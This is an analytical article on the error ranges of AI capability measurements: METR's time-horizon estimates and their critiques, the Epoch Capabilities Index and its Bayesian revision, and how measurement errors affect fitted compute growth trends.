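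The same two numbers give the horizon at any other success rate. For 80% it is:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that value, the model should succeed at 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The curve is shallow, so it is hard to say exactly where it crosses 50%. If the model's success rate on 12-hour tasks were 55% instead of 50%, the horizon would be about 17 hours. With a curve twice as steep, the same five-point difference would raise the horizon only to about 14 hours.

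When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What the interval covers

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on random resamples of its own data. In each round, it draws 79 task families at random from the 79 in the suite, allowing repeats, so on average about 37% of the families are missing from a round. It then resamples tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons.

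Resampling only the attempts would give an interval that is much too narrow, because a model that passes a task once will usually pass it again. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should be all passes or all failures if each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide far less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

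The interval therefore mainly shows how much the horizon might have changed if METR had built a different set of tasks of the same kind. METR considers this the largest source of uncertainty. The phrase "the same kind" is a little unclear, though, because METR chose its tasks on general principles and never exactly defined the population they represent. METR (2026) wrote that updating the suite had shown how important such a definition is.

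Until recently the intervals extended about a factor of 2 in each direction. Those for the first four models below come from the January update:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
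| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 2.4 | 5.5 |

People still read too much into the central estimates. Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more certain, because the models attempt the same tasks and a suite that happens to be easy raises both estimates. But Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

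The bootstrap accounts only for uncertainty from the sample of tasks and attempts. It fits the same type of curve in every round, assumes the human times are exact, and never includes a kind of task that METR left out of its suite.

### Other ways to fit the same data

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting software. The software had used regularisation, a common technique, to penalise steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake couldn't have shown up in the old intervals, because every resample had gone through the same software.

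Later that month METR tested how much other choices mattered. It focused on Opus 4.6, whose estimate depended most on assumptions because it had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | about 9 h |
| Rough correction for noise in task lengths | about 8 h |
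| Lowest of the other reasonable curves | about 8 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

In the third row, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did, and its horizon fell by a quarter. This happened because the standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models occasionally fail them anyway, and the fit can only allow for those failures by making the whole curve shallower. Without the failures, the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A measure of capability should not fall when a model does better, so this is a fault in the method.

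METR tried about ten other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. The alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR then tested the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results for those tasks. The ordinary curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best, which suggests that the data are too sparse to estimate a separate steepness for each.

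Most models' time horizons change by only 5% to 10% when METR counts only its private tasks, whose instructions and solutions it hasn't published, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Those five, out of 228 tasks in total, moved the estimate by nearly five hours. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, whereas Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. That seems plausible, since Opus 4.6 is good at this type of task in general.

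All of these results are below 12 hours but still inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR says most reasonable choices give results inside that interval. It would be wrong to multiply the reductions together, because they overlap. For example, noisy task lengths are one reason the curve is shallow. Still, somebody who needed a single figure for Opus 4.6 could reasonably have chosen 8 or 10 hours.

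### Whether twice as long means equally harder

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and let the data determine its shape. For model j the formula became:

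p = σ(α_j − β f(log t))

Here α_j is the model's ability and f, which is the same for all the models, converts human time into difficulty. In a more elaborate version, Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a method for analysing exams, to estimate each task's difficulty from which models passed it. That version also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

The fitted curve is close to METR's straight line in most places, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

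Horizon estimates are also more uncertain in the flat stretch. The error in the logarithm of a model's horizon equals the error in its estimated ability divided by the slope of the curve. If the slope is a third of its normal value, an error that would normally change the horizon by a factor of 1.5 changes it by 1.5³, or about 3.4. METR's intervals can't reflect this because METR assumes a straight line in every bootstrap round. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

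Their estimates did better than a straight-line fit on all 12 measures they used to score predictions for held-out task families. Much of the improvement came from those same older models, so the reanalysis is a stronger objection to METR's figures for models like GPT-4 than to its figure for Opus 4.6. For future models, the worry is that nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay straight.

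Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons Nguyen and Fithian estimated. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of the human time those tasks take.

The 80% horizons depend even more on the statistical model. METR's original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same kind of data, got 0.8 minutes. Its model let tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, and at an 80% success rate the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation because METR fits it to all tasks of a given length, and the reanalyst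 partly conceded the point. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's for recent AI models. The results probably differ because the reanalysis treated experts' guesses of task length like measured times, so errors in the guesses looked like differences in difficulty.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. This agrees with a simple calculation, in which a model with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If mistakes made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

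### Errors in the human times

The vertical axis of METR's chart is human time, and METR knows many of those times only roughly. METR compared repeated attempts and found that about 80% of individual people's times were within a factor of 3 of a task's "true" length. The factor was 4 for experts' estimates. That factor of 4 widens to about 5.6 for a 90% range, between Epoch AI's Confident and Likely bands for compute. The longest tasks have the worst data, since METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

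These errors in task length tend to inflate the longest time horizons. If several tasks really take 10 hours and their estimates are noisy, the ones listed at 20 hours will mostly be overestimates, and a model that passes them will appear to have a longer horizon than it does. METR tried two corrections for Opus 4.6 and other recent models. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours reduced their horizons by 10% to 15%. For the other correction, SIMEX, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

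In November 2026, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final intervals in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which made them 14% wider. A 14% increase on a logarithmic scale would stretch the interval for Opus 4.6 from 5–66 hours to about 4.4–84 hours. The change is small because the errors for different tasks partly cancel.

A shared error is much more harmful. If every human time is too long by some factor, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and the curve fits just as well. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6 at 5 or 28 hours instead of 12. Such an error could easily arise, for example if METR had hired unusually fast or slow people.

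METR's treatment of failed human attempts is one possible source of shared error. If somebody gives up after six hours, the task would have taken that person more than six hours, but METR uses only the times of people who succeeded. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would cancel much of the reduction from the other corrections. Kwa argues for leaving them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. If so, the right correction is between zero and ErnestScribbler's figures.

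A time horizon also depends on whose time is measured, much as a training compute estimate depends on what counts as training compute. METR compares its testers, who start without any knowledge of the project, to new hires or freelancers, and says that an experienced employee would probably be faster. A 12-hour horizon in newcomers' time might be only a few hours in the time of somebody who wrote the code. Both figures are valid, but an interval around one won't necessarily include the other.

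### When a model outgrows the tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit. The top of the model's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, and METR got it by extending the curve beyond the range of its data.

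If a model passed every attempt at every task, a larger h would always make the results more likely, so the fit would give no finite estimate. This is the measurement ceiling, and models approach it gradually. METR reached it in practice on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the model as reaching the upper edge of METR's range. METR added no later models to that version of the chart.

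Near the ceiling, "at least X" is a better statement than a symmetric interval. For Opus 4.6, "12 hours, within a factor of 2.4" has the right lower end but stops at 29 hours, although the data allow much more. "Within a factor of 5.5" has the right upper end but starts at about 2 hours, which the data practically rule out. METR's own asymmetric interval is more accurate than either, but many readers will see 66 hours and think METR has evidence about tasks of that length. "At least 6 hours, with 95% confidence" contains most of what the tests really established. (The figure is 6 and not 5 because all of the 5% chance of error is now on one side.)

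Lower limits also need little data. A model that succeeds at half of all 20-hour tasks has only a 3% chance of passing five out of five. If a model passes five unrelated 20-hour tasks, an analyst can therefore be fairly confident that its horizon is at least 20 hours. An upper limit would require tasks that the model fails, and those may not exist yet.

However, lower limits are awkward to use. If two models have horizons of "at least 16 hours", nobody can rank them or calculate the improvement from one to the other. Entering both as 16 in a spreadsheet would make progress appear to stop. The lower limit can also be wrong if the human times are wrong. If the long tasks take people half as long as METR estimates, "at least 16 hours" should be "at least 8".

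METR can raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks. In January it increased its tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out the next month and used up most of that improvement. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member predicted in March that colleagues might struggle to build software tasks that could measure the true horizons of AI agents through the end of 2026. METR also has to time people on each task, and it is expensive to pay several professionals to spend a week each on a task that some of them will fail.

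### The November 2026 update

In METR's next attempt, published on 20 November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, describes the new tasks as more open-ended and far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues also published robustness checks and diagnostics for the time-horizon fit, and their methods for estimating task difficulty.

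The longer tasks help with the ceiling but make METR more dependent on estimates of human time. An error in a task's estimated length can affect every model that passes the task. If METR overestimated the new tasks' lengths by a factor of 2 overall, the bootstrap would centre its intervals on horizons up to twice as long as they should be. Those intervals could look narrower than the old ones, because the best models would again fail some tasks.

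Some of the new tasks require judgement, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are hard to express as a time horizon. A score of zero, like a perfect score, can set a limit in only one direction. It shows that the models fell below the standard METR's staff applied, but not by how much. Staff opinions also vary, unlike an automatic pass mark, so an error range for such a task would have to include disagreement between the people who judge it.

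Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often been sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the poor results. He also thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Tasks that differ from real work

The oldest complaint about time horizons is that METR's tasks aren't much like people's jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. Witkin relies partly on METR's own paper, which listed several differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, no task involves other people or AI agents, and few punish mistakes or limit resources. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

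*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of 1 to 4 hours, where the horizons of the best 2025 models fell, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training it on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

METR's intervals can't account for either problem. Bootstrapping shows how the results would vary with other samples of METR's tasks, and if all of those tasks are neater than real work, every resample will also contain only tasks that are too neat.

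Some companies have started to publish data on real work, which give an idea of the difference. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to these two numbers, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints, gives a β of 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. That is well below the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, although OpenAI's agents had the benefit of eight more months of progress.

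The two figures measure slightly different things. OpenAI estimated the task lengths, and its researchers know their own code, so a job that takes them two hours might take one of METR's testers much longer. The success rate also varied with the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models, so a different mix of tasks would have given a different horizon.

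In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Ramez Naam compares time horizons at an 80% success rate. He estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam notes that experts' greater speed could explain a gap of up to tenfold, which would still leave a factor of 3 or 4 unexplained. But a comparison at 80% is a harsh test for the benchmark, since even METR's own data give very different 80% horizons depending on the statistical model.

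METR accepts much of this criticism. It says that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. When it applied its method to other fields, it found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

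Kwa says the exact horizon of any one model was never the main result. He stands by the long-run growth rate, which depends much less on whether the tasks are typical. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* makes the same argument, citing six years of data and similar trends on other benchmarks. This is a fair answer to critics who deny that the models are improving quickly, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know how long a task they can give to Opus 4.6. For that person, "12 hours" should at least read "12 hours on METR's software tasks, measured by how long they take a newcomer". The error in applying that figure to other work could be far larger than the published interval.

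## Error ranges for a composite capability index

METR's time horizons come from one set of tasks, which became too easy for the best models in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lessens that problem by combining benchmarks of very different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have a score. METR's time horizons are one of the 59, so the index is not an independent check on them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026. Estimating the error in that score requires knowing how the index assigns points.

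### How Epoch AI fits the index

Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability and on two properties of the benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. This is the S-shaped curve from benchmark imputation, with capability in place of compute. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

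| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

The software estimates the difficulties and slopes together with the capabilities, from all the scores at once. This can rank two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. As an invented example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1.

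| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

If we fix Model A at 120, its score of 50% means the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 120. Model B's 88% on the same benchmark puts it 20 points higher, at 140. B's 27% on the hard benchmark puts it 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, which must be 150. Model C's 73% on the hard benchmark puts it 10 points above that, at 160. So C is 40 points ahead of A, although they share no benchmark.

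The comparison depends entirely on B. If B had scored 22% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, the estimates of that benchmark's difficulty and C's capability would both be about 3 points higher, even with no change in C's own score.

In the real data, many models link the benchmarks, but the zero and the unit of the scale are still arbitrary. Expected scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all the distances are doubled and all the slopes halved. Epoch AI sets the zero and the unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026), a critique of AI capability measures, points out that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

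### What makes a score uncertain

An error in a benchmark score, s, turns into an error in capability roughly as follows:

error in capability ≈ error in score ÷ (α × s × (1 − s))

At a score of 50%, an error of 4 percentage points on ARC-AGI shifts the capability estimate by about 0.8 points, while the same error on WeirdML shifts it by about 2 points.

As with benchmark imputation, the error grows as a model's score approaches 100%. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* gives a simplified example using the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A score of 50% implied an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% implied 176, give or take 4. The second error is 5.3 times the first, as the formula predicts if scores are equally noisy at every level. Epoch AI assumes that scores are less noisy near 0% and 100%, and under its rule the error would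 grow by a factor of only 2.3.

More scores narrow the interval. With 16 equally informative and independent scores, it would be half as wide as with four. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It also leaves out models from before 2023 because the data on them are sparse. Noisy estimates could be misleading, according to the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Sparse data can be a problem for the newest models too. In one set of figures, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's o1 an interval of 140.9 to 143.7, less than 3 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 13 points wide, from 156 to 169, probably in part because fewer benchmarks were still hard enough to test it.

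Errors cancel less when the benchmarks resemble each other. The list includes two versions of ARC-AGI and several mathematics tests, and a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its general level will do well on all the mathematics tests. METR gives each task in a large family less weight for this reason. Epoch AI's published formula has no such correction, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow for models with uneven skills.

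Selective reporting shifts the whole interval up, because a developer that publishes only its model's best results makes the estimate too high. An interval that accounted for this would extend further down. Epoch AI limits the problem by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable. Developers supply the scores for 14 of the 59 benchmarks, mostly older ones such as MMLU. Developers can also tune a model for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and closed models.

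Epoch AI's own procedure favours high scores as well. When a model has several results on a benchmark, such as from different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI takes the highest. This makes sense for measuring the upper end of what a model can do, but it also selects results that are high by chance. If four settings were equally good and each result had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of the four would be about 3 points too high on average. This bias tends to be larger for models tested in more settings.

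### Why old scores move

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. In the invented example, suppose a new model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Those results imply a difficulty of 140 for the hard benchmark, while Model B's results imply 150. Weighting the two equally would give 145, and Model C's score would drop from 160 to 155.

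Corrections to a benchmark can have a similar effect. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, so Epoch AI now counts 57% as full marks, which turns a raw score of 40% into 70%. A shift in the benchmark's estimated difficulty offsets part of such a change in scores, but not necessarily all.

Because the index fixes two models' scores, new evidence about either one changes the scores of the remaining models instead. If GPT-5 did surprisingly well on a new test, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would tend to fall.

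A score should come with the date it was looked up. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, but some of the 13-point difference could come from refitting or from a change of method between those dates.

### The Bayesian revision

Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model in early November 2026. Until then, it had found the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted the scores, and had put an interval around each capability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new approach gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

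The old intervals had two weaknesses. According to Lewis, the old fit included a mild penalty on large values, similar to the one METR removed from its own software, and the intervals didn't account for the bias this penalty causes. Lewis thought the effect on the ECI was probably small. A more practical weakness is that a separate interval for each model doesn't show whether two models' errors are correlated, which readers need to know to compare the models.

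The new method produces thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Each set is a possible explanation of the scores, and better explanations appear more often. Epoch AI reports the average of a model's capability over all the sets, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the assumptions behind the method are right, the model's true capability has a 90% chance of being inside this interval. Statisticians call this a credible interval. The 90% in a traditional confidence interval is instead how often the method's intervals would contain the true value over many repetitions. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It uses only benchmark scores, so a model's release date, developer and training compute do not affect the result.

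Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI rescales every set to put them at exactly 130 and 150. The uncertainty about them becomes part of every other model's interval, and it matters most for models far from both. Claude Fable 5.2 is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than twice the distance between the two fixed models. If GPT-5 were 5% further above Claude 3.5 Sonnet than estimated, Fable 5.2 would score 172 instead of 174, and other recent models would drop by similar amounts.

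The new method also has a problem with perfect scores. It models noise with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes a score of 100% to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% would by itself put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Using 99% instead would give 22 points, and 99.99% would give 44.

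The model's other scores make the estimate less extreme, but a perfect score is weak evidence for such a high value. A model that gets 90% of such questions right has a 4% chance of a perfect score on a 30-question test, and a 90% success rate corresponds to a capability only about 10 points above the test's difficulty. Every set uses the same 99.9%, so the published intervals leave out the error from this choice.

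### The chance that one model is ahead

Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 with 161 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 160, ProPakistani reported. A one-point lead is small next to an interval of 156 to 169, but the intervals alone can't show whether the two models were tied. As with time horizons, an error that affects both models widens both intervals but hardly changes the gap between them.

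To see how much this matters, suppose that GPT-5.5 Pro's interval was also 13 points wide and that both errors follow a bell curve:

| Correlation between the two errors | Chance that Fable 5 is ahead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 71% |
| 0.99 | 96% |

The two intervals are identical in every row.

An analyst who uses the Bayesian method doesn't have to guess the correlation. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index in November 2026 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A standard run gives 4,000 sets of capability estimates, each covering both models, so the analyst can find the chance that Fable 5.2 is ahead by counting the sets in which it is higher. A count of 3,000 would give a 75% chance. The two published intervals alone are not enough for this calculation.

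A model can also lead the index without being good enough for a job. Hong tried both models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### One scale or four

All of these intervals depend on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used a single scale mainly for simplicity, because methods of joining different benchmarks were largely untested. The results looked sensible, but the order of the best models can depend on the subject. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone.

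In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI built a Bayesian version with four scales because they wanted to include people as well as models, which doesn't work well with one scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers named the scales fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

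But the data were too sparse to determine all this on their own. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore assumed that experts were at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models was likely to improve on the last.

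With those assumptions, all ten runs gave the same four abilities, but four runs reached a second solution that explained the scores equally well while placing the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. The best models had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence in the six majority runs, but not in the other four. The estimates for frontier models were the same in both solutions, so the difference mainly affects comparisons with people.

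An interval from the six majority runs would leave out the second solution. Giving the first solution a probability of 60% would also be wrong, because the number of runs that reach each solution can depend on where the runs start. An analyst with these results should report both solutions, each with its own interval.

### Whether ten points always mean the same amount

Epoch AI considers only differences between ECI values meaningful. In theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Other quantities may not grow by equal amounts for equal gains in ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, for example, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

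Lewis disagrees that the differences have a fixed meaning. Statements about the size or speed of progress need an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere. The Celsius scale has this property, but exam marks don't. A student who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better than one who scores 4, but we wouldn't conclude that the first is 50% better. A test that is loosely connected to a skill can rank people, but measuring how much they differ requires a very tight connection.

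According to Lewis, the distances between ECI scores come from the assumed S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, only because of the curve's shape. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits about equally well. In a comparison Lewis cites from *A Rosetta Stone*, the line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-shaped curve explained 86.4%. Lewis admits that changing the curve would by itself change only the details, since the broad picture is similar even if the scores are replaced by ranks.

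The more serious problem is that benchmarks change along with the models, because people design new ones to distinguish between current models. If models improved less each year, but each new benchmark was sensitive to smaller differences than the last, benchmark results could keep rising as steadily as before. The fit can reveal this slowdown only if we assume that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

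Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. One would expect this if the measuring instrument had changed, but Lewis concedes that it isn't proof. The newer benchmarks may be more sensitive, in which case the fit handles them correctly.

A possible remedy is to use only benchmarks with equal slopes. A ten-point increase would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every benchmark, and Lewis accepts that this would be a true interval scale. But the scale would measure success at benchmark questions, and nobody knows how to convert that into general capability.

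Epoch AI's position is defensible in a narrower sense. If its curve is right, a 10-point gain anywhere on the scale multiplies a model's odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, which people can check against new scores. The claim about equally impressive gains is harder to defend. *A Rosetta Stone* estimates that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people found it less impressive. The paper suggests that this may be due to sparse data on early models and the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lewis thinks the distances are only a product of the assumptions.

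Time horizons don't provide a more natural scale. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one release would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the increase corresponds to 6 or 7 index points.

This dispute affects some statements about uncertainty more than others. Stretching part of the ECI scale while keeping the models in order would change the gaps between models and the widths of their intervals, but not the number of sets in which Fable 5.2 is above GPT-6.2 Astra. Refitting the index with a different curve might change that number a little, but "a 75% chance of being ahead" is still safer than "3 points ahead, give or take 5".

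## From single estimates to trends

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. That interval looks narrow given that many of the compute figures behind it could be off by a factor of 3 or more. A growth rate can be more certain than the figures it comes from, but only if the errors in those figures don't change over time.

### Which errors survive in a trend

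To find a growth rate, an analyst usually plots the logarithm of compute against release date and fits a straight line through the points. Growth of 5× a year gives a slope of ln 5, or about 1.61. If the estimate for model i has an error eᵢ on the logarithmic scale, the error in the fitted slope is:

error in slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is the model's release date and t̄ is the average of all the dates. Models near either end of the period affect the slope much more than those in the middle. If every estimate has the same error, the slope doesn't change, because the early and late models push it equally far in opposite directions. Independent errors mostly cancel, but errors that grow with time tilt the line.

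The table shows what happens with 25 models spread evenly over four years, if the true growth rate is 5× a year.

| Errors in the estimates | Growth rate the trend shows |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0× |
| Independent, each within a factor of 3 (90%) | 4.2× to 6.0× (90%) |
| Every estimate three times too high | 5.0× |
| Drift from correct to three times too high | 6.6× |
| Drift from correct to three times too low | 3.8× |
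| Correct for three years, then three times too high | about 6.8× |

A drift by a factor of 3 over four years is a factor of 3^(1/4), or 1.32, each year. Depending on its direction, the drift changes a trend of 5× per year to 5 × 1.32 = 6.6× or 5 ÷ 1.32 = 3.8×, both outside Epoch AI's interval. A sudden error in the last year has a slightly larger effect than a steady drift of the same size.

Drift affects a longer trend less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of key figures, puts total growth among the top five models since 2020 at a factor of about 10,000, which takes 5.7 years at 5× a year. A drift by a factor of 3 over that period would change the rate to 4.1× or 6.1× a year, depending on its direction. That drift alone would take up about the whole interval, leaving no room for other errors.

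A constant error still shifts forecast dates. If every estimate is three times too high, the growth rate is right, but a forecast of when somebody will pass 10^27 FLOP is about eight months too early.

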